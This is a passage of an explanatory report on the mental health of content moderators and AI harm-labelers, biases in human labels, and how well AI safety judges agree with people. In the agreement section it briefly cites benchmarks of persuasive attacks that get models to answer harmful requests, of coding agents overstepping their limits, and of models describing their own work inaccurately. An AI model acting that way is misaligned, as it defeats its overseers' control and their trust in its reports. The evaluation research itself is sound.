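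One explanation is that the workplaces with the worst material also treat people worst, and the poor treatment causes the harm. But disturbing material may itself make people withdraw from their colleagues and have trouble disengaging from work, in which case adjusting for those two factors would hide part of its effect. Spence and colleagues acknowledge that trouble disengaging from work may be a symptom of distress.

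The Seattle team's analysis has a similar problem. The team estimated the effect of hours spent viewing the material while holding constant how much people's memories of it upset them. If viewing the material causes upsetting memories, and those memories are part of PTSD, then holding them constant removed some of the effect the team was trying to measure.

A one-time survey can show that two things go together, but not which came first. The three-month follow-up in Seattle went slightly further. It found that stress, avoidance and negative thoughts at the start predicted symptoms at the end, but hours of exposure and workplace culture did not. The link with negative thoughts is unsurprising, because thoughts like "I'm a loser" are so close to depression.

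The material probably hurts some moderators, and bad conditions probably make it worse, but these studies can't show how large either effect is. Daily exposure does not harm everyone to the same degree. In the company survey, 11 of the people who saw distressing material every day scored in the healthy or low range.

### Weak measurement

Some of the confusion comes from the questionnaires. Gonzalez and Matias examined 143 studies that tested measures of trauma, burnout and well-being in related occupations, and described 12 measures that researchers could adapt for content reviewers. Most of those measures are worded for a nurse, therapist or social worker with a limited number of clients. A typical item asks about feeling unable to help a client, which hardly applies to someone who judges hundreds of posts a shift and never meets anyone in them.

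One of these measures, the Vicarious Trauma Scale, would be particularly bad for studying dose. Four of its eight items concern the work itself, including whether it involves distressing material, so people who see more of that material will score higher even if it hasn't affected them. Spence and colleagues wrote their own trauma scale for their survey, which avoids some of these problems but makes their results hard to compare with those for other professions.

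Comparisons between countries are riskier still. In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators for Meta, TikTok and other platforms in Africa, and 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress. The team concluded that African moderators were worse off than those in Europe and Asia. That may well be true, because the gap was large and other researchers had already found the longer version of the team's distress questionnaire acceptable in Kenya. But Gonzalez and Matias advise against comparing countries unless researchers have tested a scale for that purpose, since people in Nairobi and Manila may use the same answer options differently. Abdelkadir and Yang's team also recruited through moderators' online groups, which may attract people with grievances.

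Fifteen of the African moderators gave longer interviews. Much of what they described was expired work permits, poor pay, hostile workplaces and wellness programs that did not help, rather than images.

### Testing whether the job can be made safe

The reformers' case for keeping human reviewers is much stronger if protective measures work, and the few experiments so far are discouraging.

Blurring disturbing images or removing their color is among the most common suggestions for protecting moderators. Meta offers both to its moderators, UNI Global Union asks for both, and OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia from the EU's workplace safety agency, recommends blurring. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested the two methods on 309 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small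 paid tasks. Participants judged whether 32 images, 24 of them disturbing, broke rules based on Facebook's. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the images in their original form, blurred or in grayscale.

The task made people more anxious and lowered their mood in all three groups, by about the same amount. Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. Neither blurring nor grayscale significantly reduced the number of these memories. People in the blurred group said they had tried hard to imagine the details they couldn't see, which might explain why blurring didn't help.

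Real moderators can choose whether to blur images or view them in grayscale, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which 365 people picked their own format. Seventy percent chose the original images, and half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. Most people who chose blurring or grayscale thought it had made the images less intense, but their anxiety and mood changed as much as everyone else's. They also found their unwanted memories more distressing, possibly because more sensitive people had chosen those formats.

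McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, tested whether it helps to imagine bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen, a technique from a guide for journalists. They asked 100 of 202 participants in a similar task to do this. In both groups, average anxiety rose from about 9 to 14 on a scale from 6 to 24, and participants had between nine and ten unwanted memories on average. The memories were somewhat less vivid, unwanted and intrusive in the group that imagined the glass, but not significantly less distressing. The researchers concluded that nobody should recommend the technique to moderators.

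Participants who said the glass had helped them became more anxious during the task than those who said it hadn't, which is a reason to be careful with workers' own opinions of wellness programs. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, 61% of moderators said the wellbeing service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. People who used it did have fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but they were no less distressed overall. Perhaps the service helped with secondary trauma but not with overall distress, or perhaps the people who used it were the ones who most needed it.

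These experiments are limited because nearly all the participants were amateurs who saw two dozen disturbing images in one sitting, whereas a moderator may see hundreds in a day and do the job for years. The tests could also have missed small benefits that add up over time. Lewitzka and colleagues describe an earlier trial with real moderators, who worked with unaltered images for two weeks and then with altered ones for two more. Grayscale improved the positive mood of 76 moderators. Blurring frustrated another 37 and worsened their positive mood. Neither changed negative mood. Another experiment with mock moderators suggested that people feel better when they can adjust the blur on each image.

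Other measures have not done much better. McDonough and colleagues cite a study in which experienced moderators looked at pictures of baby animals during breaks and ended up more stressed. They also cite a three-month resilience program that left burnout and secondary trauma roughly unchanged.

Moderators with supportive colleagues reported less distress in the survey by Spence and colleagues, and those who rated their workplace culture higher were less depressed in both groups Gauthier and colleagues studied. But depressed people tend to see their surroundings, including their employer, more negatively, so depression could be lowering the ratings. No employer in these studies changed its culture and then measured the effect. The Seattle team calls for such trials, and for studies of company limits on workloads or exposure.

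Better pay, more breaks and secure contracts are worth having even if they prevent no psychological injuries. But these studies don't provide enough evidence for a company to promise that it will make the work safe.

### Injury claims and the Kenyan cases

Some moderators have gone to court over the work's effects on their mental health. McDonough and colleagues report that in 2020 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $52 million to moderators who had developed PTSD on the job. A settlement doesn't establish what caused anyone's illness, but a Spanish court has ruled that one moderator's mental health condition resulted from the work, according to Spence and DeMarco.

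The most serious reports come from Kenya. Facebook hired the outsourcing company Sama in 2019 to moderate content from sub-Saharan Africa, and Sama brought moderators from across the region to its office in Kenya. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite a December 2024 *Guardian* article about a medical report in which more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya were diagnosed with severe PTSD. They also cite accounts of African moderators who reviewed disturbing content for eight to ten hours a day and could not skip any of it.

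In Seattle, an interviewer diagnosed current PTSD in one of 19 moderators. The Kenyan moderators were not a random sample, so their diagnoses don't give a rate to compare with that. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to generalize from Seattle, where moderators spent under five hours a day on distressing material and more than half earned at least $90,000 a year. The Kenyan moderators seem to have had both more exposure and worse working conditions, so even this contrast can't separate the effects of exposure from those of conditions.

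### People who label for AI training

All of the health research above concerns moderators, but AI feedback replaces harm-labelers. The best-known case connecting the two jobs also involves Sama. OpenAI sent the company text describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and Kenyan workers labeled it as part of the safety screening for ChatGPT. Abdelkadir and colleagues treat this work as an extension of the moderation industry, involving the same outsourcing company and the same kind of material.

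It is unclear whether reading harmful content does as much harm as watching it. Reading may do less because the labeler doesn't see blood or hear screaming, and often knows that a model invented the scene. But the participants who saw blurred images seem to have filled in the missing details themselves, as readers routinely do. The surveys don't separate text from images well enough to settle the question, although Gonzalez and Matias cite research that links work with hate speech to unwanted thoughts and hypervigilance.

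Some AI training work involves images as graphic as anything platform moderators see. Labelers in Nairobi, for example, told AFP in 2025 about outlining wounds on dead bodies.

The Seattle comparison group included data labelers who did not expect to see distressing content. Nearly a third of the group passed the cutoff for depression, and 38.5% drank at hazardous levels, a higher share than among the moderators. The group is small and mixes labelers with customer support staff, who have stresses of their own. But the results suggest that removing harmful material from a data job will not by itself make the workers healthy. OSHwiki similarly reports that depression is 1.5 to 3 times as common among people paid to do small online tasks as in the general population.

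Red-teamers may face a greater risk than people who compare answers, because they have to think up the abuse as well as read the result. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that red-teaming could produce the same combination of repeated exposure, pressure and poor support that they saw in moderation, but they did not study red-teamers. This matters for Constitutional AI, which replaced the human comparisons but still relied on human red-teaming.

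### What replacement does for workers

AI feedback most clearly benefits the people who would otherwise have been hired to review harmful content. Never seeing the material protects them better than any wellness program could, and this matters even if only a small minority would have become ill.

For people already doing the work, the benefit is less certain. Abdelkadir and colleagues found that former moderators were more distressed than current ones. The damage may last after the job ends, or the most distressed people may be the ones who leave. Losing the income may also cause distress. Dismissal does not treat the distress moderators already have, and it may end any counseling the employer provided. Moderators who moved to another country for the job may also lose their right to stay there.

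The job moderators lose may also have been better than their alternatives. Of the 160 moderators in the survey by Spence and DeMarco, 89 had moved into moderation from customer support, and half of those said their wellbeing had improved as a result. A moderator who returns to a call center after an AI system takes over no longer sees disturbing material, but may not be happier.

None of these studies followed workers as AI replaced them, so they can't show whether those who lost their jobs recovered, found other work or saw their health get worse. These workers would also be hard to count. According to OSHwiki, there are no official figures for how many people review content, either in the EU or worldwide, and many reviewers work through chains of subcontractors. Many are also self-employed, so EU workplace safety law generally doesn't cover them.

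Replacement could also make things worse for the reviewers who remain. Suppose ten reviewers check 10,000 items a day, 500 of them disturbing, so each person sees 50 disturbing items. An AI judge then takes over 9,000 items, including 300 of the disturbing ones. If the company keeps one reviewer for the remaining 1,000, that person sees 200 disturbing items a day, four times as many as before, even though total human exposure has fallen by 60%.

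The result depends on which items the AI takes. If it handled 480 of the 500 disturbing items, the one remaining reviewer would see only 20 a day. Meta's stated plan to give AI the repetitive reviews of graphic content suggests a shift of this kind. UNI Global Union complains that AI leaves people with the more complex cases, which could be true whether or not the AI takes most of the disturbing items, because a complex case may be a sarcastic comment about a politician or a beheading video that might be news footage.

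None of the surveys here recorded how much disturbing material reviewers saw before and after an AI system began sorting their work. This omission is serious because the effect of dose is disputed. If harm rises steeply at long hours, which the Seattle team could not test, then concentrating the worst material on a few people could injure them badly even as the total number of injuries falls. The company in the example could avoid this by keeping four reviewers instead of one, so that each still saw 50 disturbing items a day, but it would save less money.

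## How fatigue and repeated exposure affect human labels

Long exposure to harmful material may also make reviewers worse at recognizing it. The case for keeping people assumes that they notice harm, so it is much weaker if they stop noticing halfway through a shift. Psychologists have studied at least four separate effects of fatigue and repeated exposure, though people usually treat them as a single problem in which reviewers get tired or numb and approve harmful material. These effects don't all push labels in the same direction.

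| Effect | What changes | Likely push on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | People take less care over later items in a session | Toward whichever label takes the least effort, often "safe" |
| Desensitization | Harmful material provokes a weaker emotional reaction | Toward "safe" |
| Illusory truth | A false claim seems truer because it is familiar | Toward "safe", for misinformation |
| Rarity | People adjust to how seldom harm turns up | Toward "safe" if they learn after each item whether they were right, otherwise unclear |

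### Fatigue within a session

People seem to call slightly fewer things hateful as a session goes on. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 44,550 labels from 908 paid online workers in the United States. Each worker marked whether each of 50 tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, as people do when they make training data for AI models. The researchers had shuffled the tweets, so the share labeled hateful should have stayed about the same throughout, but it fell.

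A straight line through the results drops by 0.00057 with each tweet. There are 49 steps from the first tweet to the fiftieth, so the total drop is

49 × 0.00057 ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

For offensive language, the slope was 0.00090, which gives 4.4 points (the paper reports 4.5, probably because of rounding). Workers called about 31% of tweets hateful at the start of a batch, and used that label roughly one-eleventh less often by the end.

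It's unclear whether the later labels were worse, because there were no correct answers to compare them with. Workers may have been too quick to see hate at first, or a mildly nasty tweet may have looked harmless after thirty vile ones. Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom is the more likely explanation, partly because the decline followed no clear pattern across the five questionnaire layouts they tried, but they say their data can't establish the cause.

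They also raise the more basic doubt that the shuffling may have failed. Everyone who received a given batch saw its tweets in the same order, so a few extra hateful tweets near the front would have affected all 15 people who labeled it. The paper's standard error for the hate speech slope, 0.00015, is about what the usual formula gives if all 44,550 labels are independent. They aren't, because 15 labels on the same blatantly racist tweet are not 15 separate pieces of evidence. If labels on the same tweet had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the standard error would be √(1 + 14 × 0.3) ≈ 2.3 times as large. The decline in hate speech labels would then not be statistically significant, but the decline in offensive language labels still would be.

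Even if the effect is real, it is smaller than some effects of questionnaire design. In earlier work by the same team, asking about hate speech and offensive language on two screens instead of one changed the rates by five to seven points. Professional labelers label far more than 50 items a day, so fatigue could affect them more. But the decline can't continue at the same pace, because it would remove nearly all the hate labels by the five-hundredth tweet.

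These workers gave yes-or-no labels. A harm-labeler who compares two answers has to pick one, so fatigue can't push the label toward "safe" in the same way. A tired labeler might pick at random or keep picking the first answer. Random picks tend to average out in training, and so do first-answer picks if the software shuffles the order. Fatigue probably does less damage to comparisons than to yes-or-no labels, though Beck and colleagues did not test comparisons.

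A longer project had a larger drop in quality. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, over about ten weeks. They labeled sentiment (mainly positive, negative or neutral), not harm. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

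The students also began to give the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, with the clearest increase in two of the three students. The researchers call this autopilot, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. In the finished dataset, 43% of labels were neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. Labels in those proportions would form runs even in random order, with an average length of

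1 / (1 − (0.43² + 0.42² + 0.15²)) ≈ 1.6.

The late runs were only a little longer than that.

The students' schedules may explain more of the decline. The later batches overlapped with tests and deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a frame of mind. The students may also have been in the same room and talking, in which case the near-perfect agreement is weak evidence that the labels were good.

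Working speed, which an employer might monitor, did not predict disagreement. The students' typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but they were no faster on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

### Desensitization and moral judgment

Seeing the same wrongdoing repeatedly makes it seem slightly less wrong. *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 2023) tested this outside the laboratory by texting news headlines to 607 American adults for 15 days. The study focused on false headlines about corporate misconduct, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby. On day 16, participants rated eight headlines they had already received and eight new ones on a scale from 0 to 100 (extremely unethical).

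The familiar headlines had an average rating of 79.40, compared with 80.85 for the new ones. Participants also felt less angry about the familiar headlines, and in a statistical analysis this reduced anger accounted for most of the difference in ratings. The first few repetitions had the largest effect. Ratings fell by 0.80 points for each unit increase in the natural log of the number of views, so seeing a headline 16 times instead of once would lower its rating by about 2.2 points (0.80 × ln 16). The second view alone would account for about 0.55 points of that drop.

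A difference of a point or two would rarely change a yes-or-no label, because it affects only items already close to the cutoff. It would affect comparisons even less. If every harmful answer seems 2 points milder than before, labelers would still choose the same answer as the worse of two.

The experiment also differs from a reviewer's job. Participants saw the same headline again, whereas a moderator who reviews violent content mostly sees different videos. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to extend to new descriptions of the same wrongdoing, but they did not test that. They also did not use graphic material, which could cause more numbness over several years than text messages did in two weeks.

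Written rules probably give some protection against desensitization, because a policy that bans videos of executions applies however the moderator feels about the video. Desensitization should matter most when labelers rely on their own sense of what is harmful, as Anthropic's early crowdworkers did. That sense is also much of what a person adds to a system of written rules, so desensitization weakens the case for keeping human labelers.

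### Belief in repeated claims

Reviewers of misinformation may start to believe it. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before, perhaps because familiar statements are easier to process. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested 199 professional content moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines. They worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs several of the paper's authors.

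The moderators first rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, half of them false. After some unrelated questions, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, an increase of 3.2 percentage points, or 7.1% in relative terms. The effect was about the same for true and false headlines.

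The team then tried a simple remedy with another 239 moderators. When they first saw the headlines, some rated how interesting they were, as before, while others rated how accurate they were. Repetition made false headlines more believable to the first group but not to the second. The remedy also worked in online samples of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines.

It is unclear how much of this happens on the job. Moderators who check posts for misinformation already ask whether each post is true, so their work resembles the remedy. The risk may be greater for people who see false claims while looking for something else. A moderator checking a post for slurs might come to believe its false claim about vaccines. Similarly, a harm-labeler might compare the tone of two medical answers without considering whether either is correct.

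*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for publication bias, repeating a statement raised belief in it by 0.37 standard deviations overall but only 0.17 for headlines. The effect was 0.42 when people had first done an unrelated task with the statements, and 0.10 when they had first judged whether the statements were true. The protection from judging truth first seems to fade after about two days. That would be a problem for reviewers who see the same conspiracy theory every week, unless judging it again renews the protection.

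Repeating a claim in different words seems to increase belief in it at least as much as repeating it word for word, though few studies have tested this. When people were clearly told that a claim was false, they believed repeated statements less than new ones on average. Warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference.

A shift of 3.2 points after one repetition is modest, but long-term exposure could have a worse effect. Lin and colleagues cite a 2019 article in *The Verge* in which former Facebook moderators said the job had made them doubt parts of Holocaust history. Neither these anecdotes nor the experiment, which lasted only one session, shows how common such changes are.

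### Missing rare harms

People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare. A radiologist who screens healthy women for breast cancer, for example, may find cancer in only one image out of 200. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin-lesion images, describes the usual form of this low-prevalence effect as more misses and fewer false alarms.

In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed people dashboard-camera clips that lasted a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. The same 16 people did the task twice. They missed 18.2% of the hazards when half the clips contained one, and 39.7% when 4% of the clips did. In another experiment, with hazards in only 1% of clips, people missed 56.9%.

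Their eyesight and attention had not obviously become worse. Psychologists separate the ability to tell hazards from safe clips (d′) from the reluctance to report a hazard (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here H is the share of hazards that people report, and F is the share of safe clips that they wrongly report as hazards. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. When hazards became rare, d′ did not change significantly (2.31 to 2.53), but c rose from 0.24 to 0.99. People could still tell hazards from safe clips, but they wanted stronger evidence before they reported a hazard.

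When hazards are rare, people miss more of them but raise fewer false alarms, which is sensible if all mistakes are equally bad. In 500 clips with 20 hazards, their actual error rates come to about 8 misses and 7 false alarms. At the error rates they had when hazards were common, they would have had only 4 misses but 41 false alarms. However, missing a pedestrian is much worse than braking unnecessarily, and missing instructions for making a nerve agent is much worse than refusing a request unnecessarily.

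The effect seems to hold for dangerous-looking targets too. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* reports two experiments in which people missed rare targets more often than common ones, whether or not the targets were threatening. Telling people about the problem did not help in the driving experiments.

But the effect disappeared when Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling people after each clip whether they had been right. People then missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, a difference that was not significant. Feedback probably teaches people that hazards are rare, which makes them more reluctant to report one.

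Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants acted as an ethics board and judged 240 proposals for scientific studies. Partway through, the researchers made unethical proposals rarer for some participants, who then began to reject ambiguous proposals they would have allowed earlier. A similar shift occurred when people judged whether dots were blue or purple, and it persisted when the researchers warned them, told them to be consistent and paid them for consistency.

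So a harm-labeler who rarely sees anything harmful could become either too lenient or too strict. The ethics task is closer to harm labeling than the driving task is, because it involves reading and judgment instead of a glimpse of a road. Labelers also seldom learn immediately whether a label was right. If anything, this evidence suggests they would become stricter about borderline items. But none of these experiments used harm labels, and a labeler who skims could still miss a dangerous sentence in a long, otherwise ordinary answer.

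Rarity was probably not much of a problem in the labeling that AI feedback first replaced, because red-team prompts made harmful answers common and labelers had to pick an answer every time.

People often do badly at finding rare items, and this matters more for the work they still do than for the labeling that AI has taken over. A moderator may have a queue of mostly innocent posts, and someone testing a well-trained chatbot may read hundreds of good answers for each bad one. The same problem affects audits, in which people check a sample of AI-labeled items to estimate the AI judge's error rate. If the judge is usually right, errors will be rare in a random sample, and the people checking it may miss them.

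### How often people contradict themselves

Some human error has causes other than fatigue or exposure. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked people who spoke both German and English to label 96 short texts as hateful or not, then asked them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who finished and passed the attention checks gave the same label 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Showing half the texts in the other language the second time did not make people less consistent.

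Suppose each person has a settled opinion of each text and departs from it at random with probability e. The two labels match if both follow that opinion or both depart from it, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.745, which gives e = 0.15.

On this simple model, about one label in seven doesn't match the labeler's opinion. This is a lot of noise, but if three people label each text and their lapses are independent, the majority label will contradict an opinion all three share only about 6% of the time.

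With 22 labelers, the model predicts that the majority label will be the same in both rounds for almost 100% of texts. The actual figure was 88.4%, probably because people really disagreed about some texts, so a few changes of mind were enough to change the majority label.

Consistency also varied widely between labelers. The most consistent labeler repeated 91.6% of their labels, and the least consistent repeated only 20%. Random labeling would have given about 50%, so the least consistent labeler was probably not just careless and may have used a very different standard in the second round. The attention checks would not have caught someone who called everything hateful, because every check item was a clear case of hate.

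Longer gaps between the two rounds did not lead to more contradictions, which suggests random variation more than steady drift. Training may also help. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a study in which experts working under closer supervision labeled abusive messages with a self-agreement kappa of 0.89. An AI judge that matches a person's labels 75% of the time may agree with them about as often as that person would on another day.

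### Reducing the errors, or at least finding them

None of these studies tracked professional reviewers' accuracy over months of exposure. Lin and colleagues tested professionals in a single session. Abdulmumin and colleagues followed three students for ten weeks, and Pillai and colleagues sent text messages to the public for two weeks. Long experience could numb reviewers or make them better at spotting coded slurs and new tricks. Companies that keep moderators' decisions and accuracy scores could probably use them to find out.

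The short-term effects weaken the human check, but most of the measured ones are small. A reviewer is still useful after a fall of 2.8 points in hate labels or 1.5 points in moral condemnation. The larger numbers, such as the 39.7% miss rate, come from a task much less like harm labeling. Lapses from tiredness may also be independent of the AI system's mistakes, in which case a tired reviewer can still catch much of what the AI misses.

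Shared errors are more worrying, because they don't average out. A hundred labelers could all become numb to the same kind of insult.

Several inexpensive measures address particular problems. Beck and colleagues recommend showing labelers items in random order. Giving each labeler a different order would be better still, since labelers would still get tired, but not always on the same items. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest watching for long runs of one label and having everyone finish a batch within a set period. Lin and colleagues suggest that moderators occasionally rate accuracy even when they are looking for something else.

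A company can check for inconsistency by repeating items near the start and end of a shift, or a month later, and seeing whether the labels change. Detecting a small effect takes many labels, though. If people call about 30% of items hateful, detecting a drop of 2.8 percentage points would take roughly 4,200 labels from early in shifts and another 4,200 from late in them, assuming different items in each set and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A large labeling operation could easily collect that many, but it couldn't reliably detect so small a change in a single person.

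Breaks and rotation between tasks are common suggestions, and reviewers need breaks for their health anyway. Both should reduce fatigue, and rotation might slow desensitization, but none of these studies tested whether either improves labels.

When harms are rare, a company can mix known harmful items into the material that reviewers check. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes experiments in which people alternated between long blocks of searching with few targets and no feedback, and short blocks with many targets and immediate feedback. They became more willing to report targets during the short blocks, and this lasted into the next long block. Known items also let the company measure how often each reviewer misses harmful items.

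Adding known harmful items to the queue to reduce misses also exposes reviewers to more harmful material. Suppose a queue of 1,000 items contains 10 harmful ones. Adding 100 known harmful items raises the harmful share from 1% to 10%. In the driving experiments, misses fell from 56.9% to 36.6% with a change of that size, but the reviewer would now read 110 harmful items instead of 10.

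## How often AI judges agree with human ones

People label too inconsistently for any AI judge to match them perfectly. In studies published in 2026, AI judges gave the same label as people on roughly 75% to 90% of items. Where researchers also compared people with each other, people usually agreed with each other about as often as the AI judges agreed with them. But nearly all of these studies checked fewer than a thousand items, and some of the headline percentages are higher than the underlying data justify.

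### The 2026 studies

The studies in the table below come from model evaluation, in which a judge labels a language model's output. The largest sample comes from *IndicSafe*, in which Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten chatbots prompts about caste, religion, health and politics in 12 South Asian languages. GPT-4o labeled each of the 60,000 answers safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, and 18 bilingual annotators labeled 3,000 of them. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasive wording in four Indian languages gets models to answer harmful requests.

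In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) extended an existing hate speech benchmark with new text about 34 identity groups and hand-labeled 900 samples. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, had AI judges and people score models' written reasoning and final answers on 20 safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe).

Two other teams studied harms that are easier to overlook. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, asked whether chatbots flatter users, pose as human or present themselves as a substitute for friends. Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, asked two experts whether an AI counselor had harmed a simulated client.

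| Study | AI judge | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | GPT-4o | 3,000 | – | 0.64 | kappa 0.67 |
| Huang and colleagues, first test | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 86.7% | 0.71 | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| Huang and colleagues, second test | Claude Opus 4.6 | 180 | 82.2% | 0.65 | 86.7%, kappa 0.73 |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 84.7% (reasoning, same score) | 0.71 (reasoning), 0.74 (answers) | 80.9%, kappa 0.62 (reasoning) |
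| Becker and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 900 | 87.6% | – | – |
| *MHSafeEval* | GPT-4o mini | 86 to 91 | 78% to 87% | 0.33 to 0.39 | – |
| Mondal and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 400 | totals only | – | – |

Most of these kappas are well above the roughly 0.44 that Google's PaLM 2 reached against crowdworkers in 2023, but the comparison is loose. PaLM 2 was choosing the less harmful of two answers, which is the task AI feedback took over from harm-labelers, and none of the studies in the table tested it.

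Some of the judges were already old in 2026, so current models may do better. But a newer or more capable judge won't necessarily agree with people more. In the second test by Huang and colleagues, which used 180 answers, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of only 0.44, against 0.65 for Claude. The comparison favoured Claude, because the researchers had reworded their rules until its verdicts matched their own reading. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns replies to users with signs of psychosis, found a similar spread. Gemini had a kappa of 0.75 against a human consensus, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. A validation result therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested, and a company that changes either should run the test again.

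The disagreements matter less when judges are used to rank chatbots than when their verdicts are used to train one. Huang and colleagues tried three judges, and each pair disagreed on between 14% and 26% of individual answers, yet all three ranked the chatbots in almost the same order. A judge that is too strict with every chatbot doesn't change the ranking, but a chatbot trained on that judge's verdicts would learn to meet its overly strict standard.

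### High agreement with a low kappa

*MHSafeEval* describes its judge as strongly aligned with the experts. Raw agreement was 78% to 87%, which sounds strong, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The published rates are enough to reconstruct the counts for the first expert, who gave a clear verdict on 91 answers.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: not harmful |
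|---|---|---|
| Expert: harmful | 75 | 7 |
| Expert: not harmful | 5 | 4 |

The two agreed on 79 of 91 answers, or 86.8%. But the expert called 82 answers harmful and the judge called 80 harmful, so chance agreement was already

(82 × 80 + 9 × 11) / 91² ≈ 80.4%,

which gives a kappa of (0.868 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.33.

A judge that called every answer harmful would have agreed with this expert 90% of the time, more often than the AI judge did. The AI judge recognized only 4 of the 9 answers that this expert considered acceptable, and 9 of the 23 that the second expert did. It was good at confirming harm in a set of mostly harmful answers but poor at recognizing decent counseling. The researchers also left out answers on which an expert was neutral, which probably raised the agreement because those are likely to be the hardest cases.

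Harm is rare in ordinary use, so a judge can agree with humans on most responses and still miss the harmful ones. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) gives a clear example from a different task, checking whether models described their own work accurately. The judge agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses, but it had called every response accurate and missed all three inaccurate ones. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore 0.

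Kappa can also understate agreement. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their limits, compared several AI judges with people. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation and slightly below 0 on two others, despite high raw agreement. As the paper explains, a few disagreements can sharply lower kappa when violations are very rare. A kappa near 0 on so few violations therefore doesn't show whether a judge is useful. The paper also found that most disagreements came from runs with exceptionally long logs, which looks like a real weakness in the judges rather than an effect of the formula.

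The most informative figure would be how many of the harmful items the judge caught, written as two counts, such as "2 of 3". A developer learns more from that than from "97% agreement".

### Errors that lean one way

On the 900 samples that Becker and colleagues labeled, GPT-5-mini missed 19 of the roughly 234 texts that people called hateful (8%) and wrongly flagged 58 of the rest (about 9%). False alarms outnumbered misses three to one mainly because most of the texts weren't hateful. Those non-hateful texts include many refusals that nobody would mistake for hate speech.

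The original HateBench set gives a better test, because it leaves out refusals and has human labels for about 7,800 texts. The judge flagged 748 of roughly 4,200 non-hateful texts as hateful (18%) and called 270 of roughly 3,600 hateful texts non-hateful (7%), so it does lean toward "hateful". Its accuracy also varied by target group. It scored 0.96 for text about Christians and 0.75 for text about Asian people, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms and where 1 is perfect.

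In *IndicSafe*, by contrast, GPT-4o was more often too lenient than too strict. In a sample of 400 answers, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that it had labeled 33 unsafe answers safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe. This may be partly because human annotators were instructed to choose "unsafe" when an answer felt 60/40 unsafe, while GPT-4o's prompt had no such instruction. Adding it to the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

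An AI judge with 88% raw agreement with humans could still consistently flag too much or too little, and consistent errors don't average out in training. Flagging too much produces a chatbot that refuses ordinary questions, and flagging too little produces one that helps with harmful requests.

Comparing totals can also hide how much two judges disagree about particular items. Mondal and colleagues compared only totals. In 100 Punjabi samples, people counted 68 successful attacks and the AI judge counted 72, and the AI judge's total was higher in the other three languages too. The researchers took the small gaps as a sign of strong agreement. But with totals of 68 and 72, the judges could have agreed on as many as 96 of the 100 samples or as few as 40, depending on how many of the same samples both counted as successful attacks.

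### Small and balanced samples

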